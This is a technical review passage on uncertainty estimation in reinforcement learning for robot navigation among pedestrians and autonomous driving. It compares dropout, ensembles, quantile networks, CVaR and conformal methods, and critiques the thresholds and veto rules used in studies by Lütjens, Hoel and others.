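Slowing down near a pillar is sensible because the pillar doesn't move. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) adapted the design to moving pedestrians and removed the speed term. They argue that slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for instance on a highway or near someone hostile. Their simulated robot instead steers away from directions where its collision predictions are uncertain.

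The predictor is a recurrent network, which processes observations in order and retains information from earlier ones, because a single snapshot doesn't show where a pedestrian is going. Its inputs are the pedestrian's recent positions and velocities, the pedestrian's size, the robot's past actions and the position of the goal. For each of 11 candidate headings, it outputs the probability of a collision. Five networks make 20 dropout predictions each, giving 100 per heading. This took 32 milliseconds per step on a small cloud computer. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses the same combination, with three networks and 20 dropout passes each, to estimate how uncertain a walking robot's footholds are.

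The planner chooses the heading with the lowest value of

$$\lambda_v \mathrm{Var}(P) + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{mean}(P) + \lambda_g\, t_{\text{goal}},$$

where P stands for the 100 predicted collision probabilities and t_goal is the estimated time to the goal. The final weights are λ_v = 200, λ_c = 25 and λ_g = 2.

Lütjens and colleagues also considered using the spread of Q-values. They rejected it because a Q-value combines several objectives, so its spread would mix uncertainty about collisions with uncertainty about everything else in the reward.

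A small test shows why they expected the variance to help with steering. They trained networks only on obstacles to the robot's right and then placed one on its left. For headings towards this obstacle, some predictions were "collision" and others "no collision", so the predictions themselves were useless. But the variance was high for those headings and low for headings away from it, which is enough for a planner to choose a safe direction.

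### What a variance penalty favours

The penalty uses the variance of the probabilities, which are calculated by applying the logistic function to the networks' scores. It therefore has the weakness that Kahn and colleagues avoided. If two networks score a heading at −12 and −4, both probabilities are close to 0, so their variance is almost zero even though the scores are far apart.

A second problem is that variance measures disagreement without regard to which outcome is worse. With the final weights, and leaving out the time to the goal, four possible headings have these costs:

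| Predictions for the heading | Mean | Variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 are 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 20.5 |
| 20 are 1, the rest 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 37 |
| All 100 are 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

The planner would choose a heading on which every prediction is a collision over one on which a fifth of them are. This does no harm as long as some heading is clearly safe, as there usually is with one pedestrian and 11 headings. In a dense crowd, there may be no such heading. The risk-averse estimate of Kahn and colleagues avoids this problem because uncertainty can only raise it towards 1, the value for a certain collision.

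The weight on the variance also changes during training, rising linearly from −50,000 to 200. While it is negative, the robot seeks out uncertainty. At the start, a variance of 0.01 lowers a heading's cost by 500, while a predicted collision adds at most 25. The weight stays negative for more than 99% of the rise. Kahn and colleagues wanted caution from the first flight, but this robot is simulated, so its crashes do no damage.

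Lütjens and colleagues introduced this schedule because a robot that avoids uncertainty from the start may never discover a good route. They tested it with a fixed obstacle between the robot and its goal. When the obstacle was close to the start, a robot with a constant penalty got stuck driving into it, and 80% of its runs ended in collisions. With the rising penalty, the robot learned to go around the obstacle more often. When the obstacle was further away, both versions learned to avoid nearly all collisions.

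### Unfamiliar observations

To test the full system, Lütjens and colleagues altered what the robot observed in four ways that it had never met in training. They added random noise to the pedestrian's position and velocity, dropped 20% of the observations, or hid either the velocity or the position. The baseline was a robot trained in the same way but with λ_v set to zero. They measured uncertainty by adding up the variances for all the headings at each step. Dividing by 11 gives the average per heading:

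| Observations | Summed variance | Average per heading | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.03 | Similar |
| Added noise | 0.820 | 0.07 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.12 | Fewer |
| 20% dropped | 1.93 | 0.18 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.22 | Fewer |

The variance of a set of probabilities can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half are 0 and half are 1. With the position hidden, the average variance was 0.22, so the predictions were close to an even split between "collision" and "no collision". The uncertainty estimate rose clearly under all four alterations, and in three of them the cautious robot had fewer collisions than the baseline.

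Dropped observations are the exception. They raised the uncertainty more than fivefold, to the second-highest value in the table, but the cautious robot collided about as often as the baseline. Lütjens and colleagues say that the baseline took longer to reach the goal, but they don't explain why the extra uncertainty failed to reduce collisions.

The baseline may already have coped well with missing observations. A missing observation does little damage if the next one arrives a moment later, so the input can look very unfamiliar without making the baseline's decisions much worse. If so, detecting unfamiliar inputs would not be enough to tell which decisions to trust.

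Another possible explanation is that the variance rose by the same amount for every heading. The planner compares headings, so an equal rise would increase every cost equally and leave its choice unchanged. The summed variance can't show whether this happened. An equal rise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because hiding the position raised the sum even more and did lead to fewer collisions.

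### Unfamiliar behaviour

All four alterations changed the sensor readings, but the pedestrian still behaved as in training. Lütjens and colleagues had trained the robot with pedestrians who, like the robot, moved partly out of the way to avoid a collision. In a further test, they used uncooperative pedestrians, who don't make way. The uncertainty did not rise significantly, even though this kind of situation had motivated the work.

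The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when the robot is far away, so an uncooperative one may not be a new kind of input for the networks. The networks may also generalise to such pedestrians, even if people would consider them novel. The second is that dropout tends to be overconfident, in which case a better estimator might have detected the change.

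If the first explanation is right, a better estimator would not help much. Suppose a pedestrian is three metres away and walking straight towards the robot. The networks were trained on many such cases, and the pedestrian stepped aside each time, so they all predict a low risk. An uncooperative pedestrian produces the same positions and velocities until the point where a cooperative one would have turned. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) points out that using disagreement in this way assumes that anything new in the world will also make the network's input look new.

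Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with pedestrians who walked faster than in training. They compared an ensemble of 20 networks with 20 dropout passes through one network. The networks output the robot's speed and change of heading directly, so the spread of these outputs measures uncertainty about what to do, not about whether a collision will happen. They trained the robot with one simulated person, then tested it with people moving up to eight times faster, with more people, or with noise in the observations or actions.

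As the people got faster, the ensemble's uncertainty about the robot's heading did not rise at all. The dropout estimate rose by a quarter of its starting value for each unit added to the speed multiplier. When the uncertainty passed a threshold and a person was close, the robot switched to a cautious conventional method of avoiding collisions. Flögel and colleagues chose this over braking for the reason that Lütjens and colleagues had given. Compared with a robot that never switched, it prevented these shares of collisions:

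| Change from training | Dropout | Ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100% | 79% |
| Noisy actions | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

Dropout did better in every row, which is surprising given its weaknesses in other tests. However, the comparison depends heavily on tuning. Flögel and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 in training and 0.5 in testing, which widens the spread, and found that choosing this rate well was crucial. They also set the thresholds by hand for each method after studying how the estimates responded to the same kinds of change, whereas a robot in use would meet changes that nobody had studied.

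Inspired by Lütjens and colleagues, they had first tried to replace the hand-set thresholds with a network that predicts collisions from the uncertainty estimates. They abandoned the network because it performed well only when the robot's actions were noisy.

### Ensembles in crowds

More recent planners use ensembles for crowds of up to 30 people. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* describes a robot that picks its next waypoint from a set of nearby candidates. Three networks each predict a risk score and a variance for every candidate. The robot discards a candidate if the networks disagree too much about it, or if any network predicts too high a risk in the worst cases. It then chooses the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted risk. Too much disagreement rules out a candidate instead of adding a penalty, so a very low predicted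 risk can't make up for it.

The researchers ran the robot 100 times in each of four simulated settings. They compared it with a planner that calculates risk from a hand-written rule, based on the distance to obstacles, the directions in which people are walking and the position of the goal. The robot reached its goal in these shares of the runs:

| Behaviour of the crowd | Fixed obstacle | Hand-written rule | Ensemble with vetoes |
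|---|---|---|---|
| People avoid the robot | No | 93% | 98% |
| People avoid the robot | Yes | 89% | 93% |
| People ignore the robot | No | 74% | 81% |
| People ignore the robot | Yes | 71% | 80% |

With 100 runs per setting, chance could explain any one of these differences. Together they are stronger evidence, because all four favour the ensemble and their average, about six percentage points, is roughly two and a half standard errors. The comparison doesn't show that the vetoes caused the improvement, since the ensemble planner also replaces the rule with learned predictions.

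The networks learned from 39,653 examples whose risk scores came from the hand-written rule, not from actual collisions, so their disagreement measures uncertainty about the score the rule would give. If the rule underestimates the danger of people who ignore the robot, the networks can all learn the same underestimate and show little disagreement. This may help explain why the success rate fell from 98% to 81% when people stopped avoiding the robot, although part of that fall must come from the task being harder.

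An ensemble can instead forecast where people will walk. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, trained three networks to predict a pedestrian's path over the next 4.8 seconds from the previous 3.2 seconds. The variance of the forecast, which includes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, sets the size of a zone around each person that the planned path must avoid. Uncertainty therefore changes the shape of the path, whereas a variance penalty can only change how the planner ranks candidates.

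They tested the planner on recordings of real pedestrians. When it used forecasts without uncertainty, the robot collided with a pedestrian. When the forecasts included uncertainty, the robot stayed at least 0.92 metres away, and its path only grew from 16.3 to 17.1 metres. Strictly forbidding the robot to enter the zones led to an average path of 38 metres, while limiting how quickly it could approach them gave an average of 17 metres and still kept it at a safe distance.

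These results come from only five runs for each type of rule. In a further test, the researchers recorded people in a corridor three metres wide and simulated a robot among them. With two people in the corridor, one version of the planner briefly drove the robot backwards, and the robot then passed within 0.18 metres of a person, just under the 0.2 metres the researchers had set as safe. The people couldn't react to the robot because they had walked the corridor without it.

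Several crowd planners from 2025 and 2026 estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *Don't Risk It!* (Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict a mean and variance for how close the robot will come to an obstacle on each candidate path. Training adjusts the variance so that the risk estimate matches which paths turned out to be safe. With 45 simulated pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in 85% of runs, and it did about as well under severe sensor noise. But the predicted variance, like any learned variance, may not rise in unfamiliar situations. *CoopUQ* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) samples many possible futures from a single forecasting model and trains robots to avoid places where these futures differ.

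Conformal prediction instead sets the size of the uncertain region from the forecaster's recent errors. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) tested this with crowds in which a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 metres per second, faster than in training. The success rate fell by 9% to 10%, compared with 13% to 19% for other methods. In one run, two people rushed towards the robot, the forecasts became inaccurate, and the regions around both grew much larger. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) fits the shape of the region to the direction of the errors and reports collision rates 5 to 7 percentage points below those of other leading methods in unfamiliar conditions.

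Forecasting errors can reveal an uncooperative pedestrian even when all the networks agree, because the errors depend on what the person does. However, the region can grow only after a forecast fails, so if a pedestrian behaves normally until the last moment, the robot may not have time to move away.

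## Driving policies that refuse uncertain actions

Lütjens and colleagues rejected the spread of Q-values as a measure of uncertainty because a Q-value combines collisions with everything else in the reward. But a driving policy trained by DQN already outputs Q-values, so an ensemble of such policies can measure uncertainty without a separate collision predictor. Several driving studies have done this, all in simulation. The earliest uses disagreement within the ensemble to rule out actions rather than penalise them.

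### A veto on uncertain actions

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained an ensemble with randomised prior functions to drive a truck. For each action, the controller divides the standard deviation of the members' Q-values by their mean. This ratio is the coefficient of variation:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\mathrm{sd}_k\, Q_k(s,a)}{\mathrm{mean}_k\, Q_k(s,a)} .$$

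The controller then takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those whose ratio is below an uncertainty threshold:

$$\arg\max_a\ \mathrm{mean}_k\, Q_k(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_v(s,a) < c_{\text{safe}} .$$

If every action is too uncertain, the truck carries out a preset fallback action. Suppose overtaking has a mean Q-value of 60 with a standard deviation of 1.8, while braking gently has a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 0.75. The ratios of standard deviation to mean are 0.03 and 0.015, so with a threshold of 0.02 the truck brakes gently, even though overtaking has the higher mean.

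The threshold applies only after training, because the agent has to try uncertain actions to learn about them.

### Unfamiliar vehicles on a highway

The truck and its trailer were 16 metres long and drove on a one-way highway with three lanes. Each episode had 25 cars, with preferred speeds between 15 and 35 metres per second. Once a second, the truck either braked hard or chose whether to change lanes and whether to speed up or slow down slightly. The fallback action was to stay in the lane and brake hard. The ensemble had ten members and a prior scale β of 50.

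To choose the threshold, Hoel and colleagues looked at the ratio for the actions the truck chose in familiar traffic. After about four million training steps, it settled at around 0.01 and varied little, so they set the threshold at 0.02. They then tested the truck in situations with three kinds of vehicle it had never met in training.

The first was an oncoming vehicle. The ratio was consistently above 0.2, more than ten times the threshold.

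The second was a car stopped 300 metres ahead, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. The truck was travelling at 25 metres per second and could detect vehicles up to 200 metres away. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late and hit the car. The ensemble's mean Q-values also favoured holding the same speed while the car was far away, which would have led to a crash. But the ratio rose above the threshold as soon as the car came within range, and the truck braked hard. It needed about 78 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, so it had plenty of room.

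In the third test, a car approached from behind in the neighbouring lane at 55 metres per second, while a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. The DQN agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble's mean Q-value was also highest for the lane change, but the ratio for that action was above 0.025. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a ratio of about 0.015, so the truck did that and overtook once the fast car had passed.

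In the second and third tests, the ensemble estimated the actions' values no better than DQN did, and only the veto prevented a crash. The third test also shows the benefit of judging each action separately, since the policy could rule out the lane change without making the truck brake hard. But this worked only for a narrow range of thresholds, since 0.01 would have ruled out gentle braking too, and a value a little above 0.025 might have allowed the lane change.

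These tests are demonstrations, and Hoel and colleagues give no collision rates for them. Braking happened to be a good response to a stopped car, but it could be dangerous with a fast vehicle close behind in the same lane. The researchers say a real vehicle would probably still need an underlying safety system.

### Rare events at an intersection

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied the same rule to a car crossing one or two streams of traffic. Up to four other vehicles approached at 8 to 12 metres per second. A quarter of them stopped at the intersection, and the rest drove through regardless of what the car did. Four times a second, the car chose to go first, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. The fallback was to give way, braking much harder than usual.

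The ensemble again had ten members, but β was only 1 because the rewards were small (1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and a small penalty for jerky driving). In familiar traffic, the ratio for the chosen actions averaged about 0.04, and 99% of values were below 0.15. Hoel and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.2, ten times the highway value.

Without the threshold, the trained car still had occasional collisions in familiar traffic. In one of them, it did not brake early enough to avoid a crash. The ratio had risen sharply while the car was making the wrong choices. With the threshold, the car braked in time and had no collisions in the 100 test episodes, although that is a small sample for judging safety.

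The researchers attribute the high uncertainty to the rarity of such situations in training, which leaves the networks with few examples for learning to cancel their random priors. An ensemble can therefore flag rare situations within its training distribution as well as situations outside it.

They also tested the car with traffic at fixed speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second. The threshold prevented most of the collisions, and the car used the fallback in more episodes as the traffic got faster. With a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second, both DQN and the ensemble wrongly predicted that the car would get across first. The car would have been hit in both cases, but the ensemble's ratio rose above the threshold for every action just before it was too late to stop.

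### Why the ratio is a poor measure

Dividing the spread by the mean makes the result depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. Suppose an action's Q-values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the ratio is 0.02. Subtracting 9 from every Q-value lowers the mean to 1 and raises the ratio to 0.2, although the estimates are no more uncertain.

A designer could cause this shift by subtracting 0.09 from the reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes that never end, this lowers every Q-value by 0.09/(1 − 0.99) = 9. The shift doesn't change which action is best, but it could make the controller refuse every action.

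The ratio also rises when an action becomes less valuable. Suppose the members all predict that a crash is becoming likely, and their mean Q-value falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while their standard deviation stays at 0.04. The ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.4, which is above the intersection study's threshold, even though the members disagree no more than before. This may explain some of the rise before the crash in that study. The veto would still have been useful, but it would have been responding to a crash the members predicted rather than to uncertainty about the action.

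Negative Q-values cause a worse problem. If the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the ratio is −0.8. Taken literally, the rule accepts this action because −0.8 is below any positive threshold. Using the absolute value of the ratio would fix this, but the ratio would still become very large whenever the mean was close to zero.

In their 2021 study of the truck at an intersection, Hoel and colleagues used the variance of the Q-values instead. This removes the dependence on the zero point but introduces a dependence on the size of the rewards:

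| Change | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Every Q-value falls by 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Every reward is ten times larger | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |

A variance threshold therefore can't be reused on a vehicle with a different reward function. The 2021 rule is also less flexible than the earlier one. It checks only the action with the highest mean Q-value, and if that action is too uncertain, it switches to the backup policy without checking the next-best action. Under this rule, the truck in the highway test with the speeding car would have braked hard instead of gently.

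### Measuring chance and ignorance together

The variance of ordinary Q-values measures only ignorance. Ensemble quantile networks, the method that gives the 2021 study its title, estimate chance as well.

Each ensemble member predicts the whole distribution of returns for an action by predicting its quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the value that a fraction τ of returns fall below. The network takes τ as an extra input and outputs the matching quantile. For τ = 0.1, training penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles where about 10% of returns are lower. Each member also has its own randomised prior function.

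Write Z for the return that member k predicts at level τ. The truck accepts the best action only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\mathrm{mean}_k\, Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)\big] < \sigma_a^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathrm{mean}_\tau\, Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)\big] < \sigma_e^2 .$$

The first condition limits the spread across quantiles, which represents chance. The second limits the spread across members, which represents ignorance. A small example with two members and four equally likely outcomes shows how they work:

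| Returns predicted by member A | Returns predicted by member B | Mean | Chance | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 10, 10, 10 | −10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 75 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | −10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 18.75 | 0 |

In the first row, the members agree that one attempt in four ends badly. In the second, each member predicts a single result with certainty, but their predictions differ. In the last row, the method misses the members' disagreement. Only member B predicts a possible crash, yet the measure of ignorance is zero because both members have the same average. The measure of chance is also only a quarter of its value in the first row, because the method averages the members' quantiles before calculating the variance.

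### Training for the worst outcomes

A quantile network also allows the agent to choose actions by their bad outcomes instead of their average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} Z_\tau\, d\tau .$$

For the returns −10, 10, 10 and 10, CVaR is −10 at α = 0.25, 0 at α = 0.5 and 5 at α = 1, where it equals the ordinary mean. A risk-averse agent picks the action with the highest CVaR both during and after training.

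Hoel and colleagues first tested this with a single quantile network in sparse traffic, where about one car appeared every ten seconds and buildings hid the crossing road. The other cars didn't brake for the truck, so its mistakes were more likely to end in a crash. These were the results:

| Training | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 10.7% | 15.9 s |
| Quantile network, α = 1 | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
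| Quantile network, α = 0.5 | 0.1% | 24.0 s |

The agents trained on average return drove through at full speed when they saw no cars. The risk-averse agent slowed down until it could see, so it could still stop.

The collision rate of 10.8% follows from the reward rather than from a failure to learn. Crossing earns 10, a collision costs 10, and the discount factor is 0.95 per second. The reward for crossing is therefore worth about 4.4 at the start if the truck crosses in 15.8 seconds, but only 2.9 if it takes 24 seconds. If a crash happens at about the time the truck would have crossed, driving fast has an average value of 0.892 × 4.4 − 0.108 × 4.4, or about 3.5, which is better than the 2.9 for driving slowly. But the worst half of the fast policy's outcomes has a mean of only about 2.5, so an agent with α = 0.5 goes slowly. The quantile network had predicted the possible collision before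 its policy drove into the intersection, so no measure of ignorance would have flagged the risk.

Designers could also make a truck more careful by increasing the penalty for collisions, but Hoel and colleagues warn that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training.

A designer also cannot train an agent with α = 1 and lower α afterwards. Suppose one action earns nothing, while another leads to a choice between a gamble and a certain reward of 1. A risk-averse agent should take the second action and then the certain reward. But if the return estimates come from an agent that would gamble, the second action looks risky, so the risk-averse agent chooses the first action and earns nothing. Each value of α therefore needs its own training run, whereas a designer can adjust the thresholds σ_a and σ_e after training.

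### Thresholds in dense traffic

In the second scenario, a new car appeared every two seconds on average, and the truck also had to guess which cars would turn. In one episode, a car slowed behind another that was turning. The quantile network predicted that the slowing car would probably turn too, and going first had the highest mean return. But the predictions included a small chance of a collision, which gave the return a variance of 12. With a stricter limit on this variance, the truck stopped and avoided the crash.

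Hoel and colleagues trained each type of agent five times and tested every trained agent on the same 1,000 episodes. The average results for some of them were:

| Agent | Limit on chance, σ_a | Limit on ignorance, σ_e | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | – | – | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Single quantile network | none | – | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ensemble with priors | – | none | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
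| Ensemble quantile networks | none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble quantile networks | 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble quantile networks | 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble quantile networks | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Without either uncertainty threshold, the ensemble quantile networks reduced collisions from DQN's 4.0% to 0.9% with almost no delay, so better training accounts for more of the improvement than refusing actions does. Limiting aleatoric uncertainty then prevented most of the remaining collisions but added 15 seconds to the crossing.

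The limit on epistemic uncertainty removed the last collisions (0.3%) and added only 1.7 seconds of delay. Removing them with a stricter limit on aleatoric uncertainty added 24 seconds. This suggests that the remaining collisions happened in situations the agents had rarely seen in training, as in the 2020 intersection study. Zero collisions on a fixed set of episodes doesn't mean zero risk, but the comparison of delays is still informative.

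### Faster cars, longer waits

In the test with cars faster than any in training, the truck started at 7 metres per second. Its backup policy was to stop if it could do so before the intersection, and otherwise to follow the learned policy. Always stopping could have left the truck standing in the path of the traffic. A high uncertainty estimate therefore helps only if it comes while the truck can still stop before the intersection. The truck needs about 8 metres to stop at 7 metres per second, and almost 38 metres at 15 metres per second.

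A strict enough limit on epistemic uncertainty kept collisions close to zero as the traffic got faster, for both the ordinary ensemble with priors and the ensemble quantile networks. With the limit, the truck waited in the episode with a car approaching at 23 metres per second, which had previously ended in a crash.

Refusing uncertain actions also led to more timeouts, which are episodes in which the truck hasn't crossed after 100 seconds. A truck that always waits will never collide, so a low collision rate means little without the timeout rate. The truck waited more often as the cars got faster, which shows that the uncertainty estimate responded to unfamiliar traffic. But the controller had no way to find out when a gap between fast cars was large enough, so it could only wait.

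Hoel and colleagues also varied the prior scale β and the number of members K, keeping the limit on ignorance at σ_e = 2. Their defaults were β = 300 and K = 10. When either β or K was too small, the members' Q-values didn't spread enough to trigger the backup policy, and the truck had more collisions with fast cars. The effect of β is partly due to the fixed limit, since a smaller prior produces smaller differences in the Q-values, which are less likely to exceed it. A lower limit might have offset some of this effect.

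Familiar traffic gave little warning that β was too small. With no threshold, the ensemble had these results in dense traffic:

| Members | β | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.0% | 29.4 s |
| 10 | 100 | 2.8% | 32.1 s |
| 10 | 300 | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 44.6 s |
| 3 | 300 | 3.0% | 34.8 s |
| 30 | 300 | 1.9% | 34.6 s |

Even without priors, the truck drove reasonably well and crossed faster than with any other setting. A designer who judged the ensemble only by its driving in familiar traffic might therefore choose a β too small for it to detect unfamiliar situations. When β was very large, the trainable networks had trouble adapting to the priors.

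The agents that estimated uncertainty also took longer to train. On a desktop computer, three million steps took 12 hours for DQN, 24 for a single quantile network, 72 for the ensemble with priors and 96 for ensemble quantile networks. Hoel and colleagues had not optimised the code for speed. In the highway study, which used smaller networks, five million steps took 36 hours for DQN and 72 for the ensemble.

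### From a switch to a sliding scale

A hard threshold treats an action just above it as completely untrustworthy and one just below it as completely safe. The highway study suggested passing a continuous confidence score to a more advanced safety system instead, and later work has looked for other alternatives to a fixed cut-off.

One approach is to check whether the learned policy could do worse than an ordinary one. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) estimates how far a policy's performance might drop, using the bootstrap for errors from insufficient data and an ensemble for errors in fitting the networks. A baseline driving policy sets a lower limit on performance. The method identified potentially unreliable decisions by policies trained on different amounts of data in a left turn across traffic.

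Another approach is to use the ensemble to compare two candidate actions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025), a safety filter proposes a correction to the learned action, and an ensemble with randomised priors evaluates both actions. Greater uncertainty shifts the choice towards the safer action, so the designer doesn't have to set an uncertainty threshold.

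*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by using uncertainty to adjust how strict the filter is. The simulated car crosses an intersection without traffic lights and controls its acceleration and steering directly. Five quantile networks with randomised priors evaluate its actions, and the policy maximises their average CVaR at α = 0.25.

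Li and colleagues measure ignorance by how much the members' CVaR estimates differ. This detects disagreement that comparing averages would miss. In the earlier example, one member predicted a return of 5 every time and the other predicted a possible −10. Their averages are equal, but their CVaR values at α = 0.25 are 5 and −10. Li and colleagues add this measure of ignorance to the variance within the worst outcomes, which represents chance, and take the square root of the sum to get a total uncertainty σ.

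The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies a set of distance constraints. A term δ makes these constraints looser when it is positive and tighter when it is negative:

$$\delta(\sigma) = \begin{cases} \eta(\sigma_{95} - \sigma), & \sigma < \sigma_{97.5} \\ \eta(\sigma_{95} - \sigma_{97.5}) - 2\eta(\sigma - \sigma_{97.5}), & \sigma \ge \sigma_{97.5} \end{cases}$$

Here σ₉₅ and σ₉₇.₅ are the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of the uncertainty, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The filter is therefore looser than its standard setting in about 95% of situations. It is tighter in the rest, and tightens twice as steeply in the most uncertain 2.5%.

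In a left turn through denser traffic than in training, one version of the system compared with its simpler variants as follows:

| Version | Reached the goal | Collision or other violation | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed filter | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Filter adjusted by uncertainty | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The adjustable filter halved the violations without stopping the car from crossing. The best competing method reached the goal in 81.6% of episodes and had violations in 16.5%. The fixed filter had the fewest violations, mainly because the car hardly moved. The car had also trained with that filter on, so it had little experience of crossing.

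It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the uncertainty estimate. The adjustable filter is looser most of the time, and a fixed filter loosened by the same average amount might also have freed the car. Kahn and colleagues ran this kind of control for their quadrotor by replacing the uncertainty term with a constant, but Li and colleagues did not test such a variant.

They argue that backup policies that take over at a threshold depend too much on the scenario and on hand-picked values. One such method in their comparison got stuck in 47.3% of the dense left turns. However, its trigger is the predicted risk of a violation rather than disagreement within an ensemble, so the result is little evidence about the rule that Hoel and colleagues used. The percentiles in the new filter are also design choices, and they depend on the situations the designer used to calculate them.

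The training method also weakens the uncertainty estimate, because each network learns from the average of all five networks' predictions for the next state. As the corridor example showed, a shared average prevents disagreement about later states from spreading back to earlier ones. The car may therefore have less warning of an unfamiliar situation a few seconds ahead than it would if each network learned from its own predictions.

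One demonstration does show an advantage over Hoel and colleagues' truck, which could only have stopped and waited in the same situation. Three crashed vehicles blocked the car's path through the intersection, which is rare in training. Uncertainty rose sharply as the car approached, and the filter made it brake, creep around the wrecks and give way to another vehicle. Uncertainty then fell, and the car sped up again until it met the next obstruction.

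Increasing the ensemble from three networks to five improved the results, but using seven or ten brought no consistent further gain. On a powerful graphics processor, the whole calculation took 22 milliseconds on average and always less than 60, which is fast enough for the car to make its ten decisions a second.

### Using uncertainty to choose the training

Hoel and colleagues suggested in all three studies that uncertainty might be even more useful for directing training towards situations the agent can't yet handle. Several 2026 studies have tried this.

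In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a car to cross intersections using a camera and a laser scanner. During training, the car received advice from a rule-based driver whenever its estimated uncertainty, from either chance or ignorance, exceeded a chosen percentile of recent values, so the threshold moved as the agent learned. The car followed the advice for five steps and then had to drive without advice for the next five.

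Abouelazm and colleagues used several quantile heads on shared layers and measured ignorance by the variance of the heads' CVaR estimates, averaged over all actions. This average suits a decision about whether to ask for help, but it can't show which action to refuse.

At intersections the car had not seen in training, these were the shares of successful crossings:

| Agent | Moderate traffic | Heavy traffic |
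|---|---|---|
| Single quantile network, no advice | 67% | 55% |
| Advice for one step at a time | 67% | 53% |
| Advice for five steps at a time | 74% | 61% |
| With an added rule for stopping | 76% | 67% |

Advice for single steps didn't help, so the benefit depended on following the expert through a whole manoeuvre. The gains are modest compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about five percentage points). The comparison also lacks an agent that receives advice at random moments, so it doesn't show that timing the advice by uncertainty helped.

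After training, a stopping rule slowed the car to a halt whenever its estimate of the uncertainty due to chance exceeded the 90th percentile of the values in a validation set. This rule also uses a threshold, but it measures chance rather than disagreement, so the improvement isn't evidence that disagreement detects unfamiliar situations.

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) also gives a driving agent more guidance when the members of an ensemble disagree. These members predict what the sensors will detect next rather than the Q-value, which creates a risk at blind intersections. If an approaching car stays hidden behind a building, the members can agree perfectly because they all correctly predict that the sensors will detect nothing.

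In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained 32 simulated cars together, all controlled by the same network. Half of the cars earned extra reward for increasing the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, which they could do only by creating situations that the policy handled poorly. Rewarding the increase in uncertainty rather than its level kept them from just approaching cars that were already uncertain. The researchers estimated uncertainty from five dropout passes through the network because this was simpler than training an ensemble.

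The cars with the highest estimated uncertainty crashed, left the road or failed to finish 14.8 times as often as those with the lowest, so even an estimate that takes little compute identified difficult situations well. The policy also transferred better to recorded traffic from other datasets. On nuPlan, for example, the share of cars that reached their goals rose from 98.3% to 99.2%.

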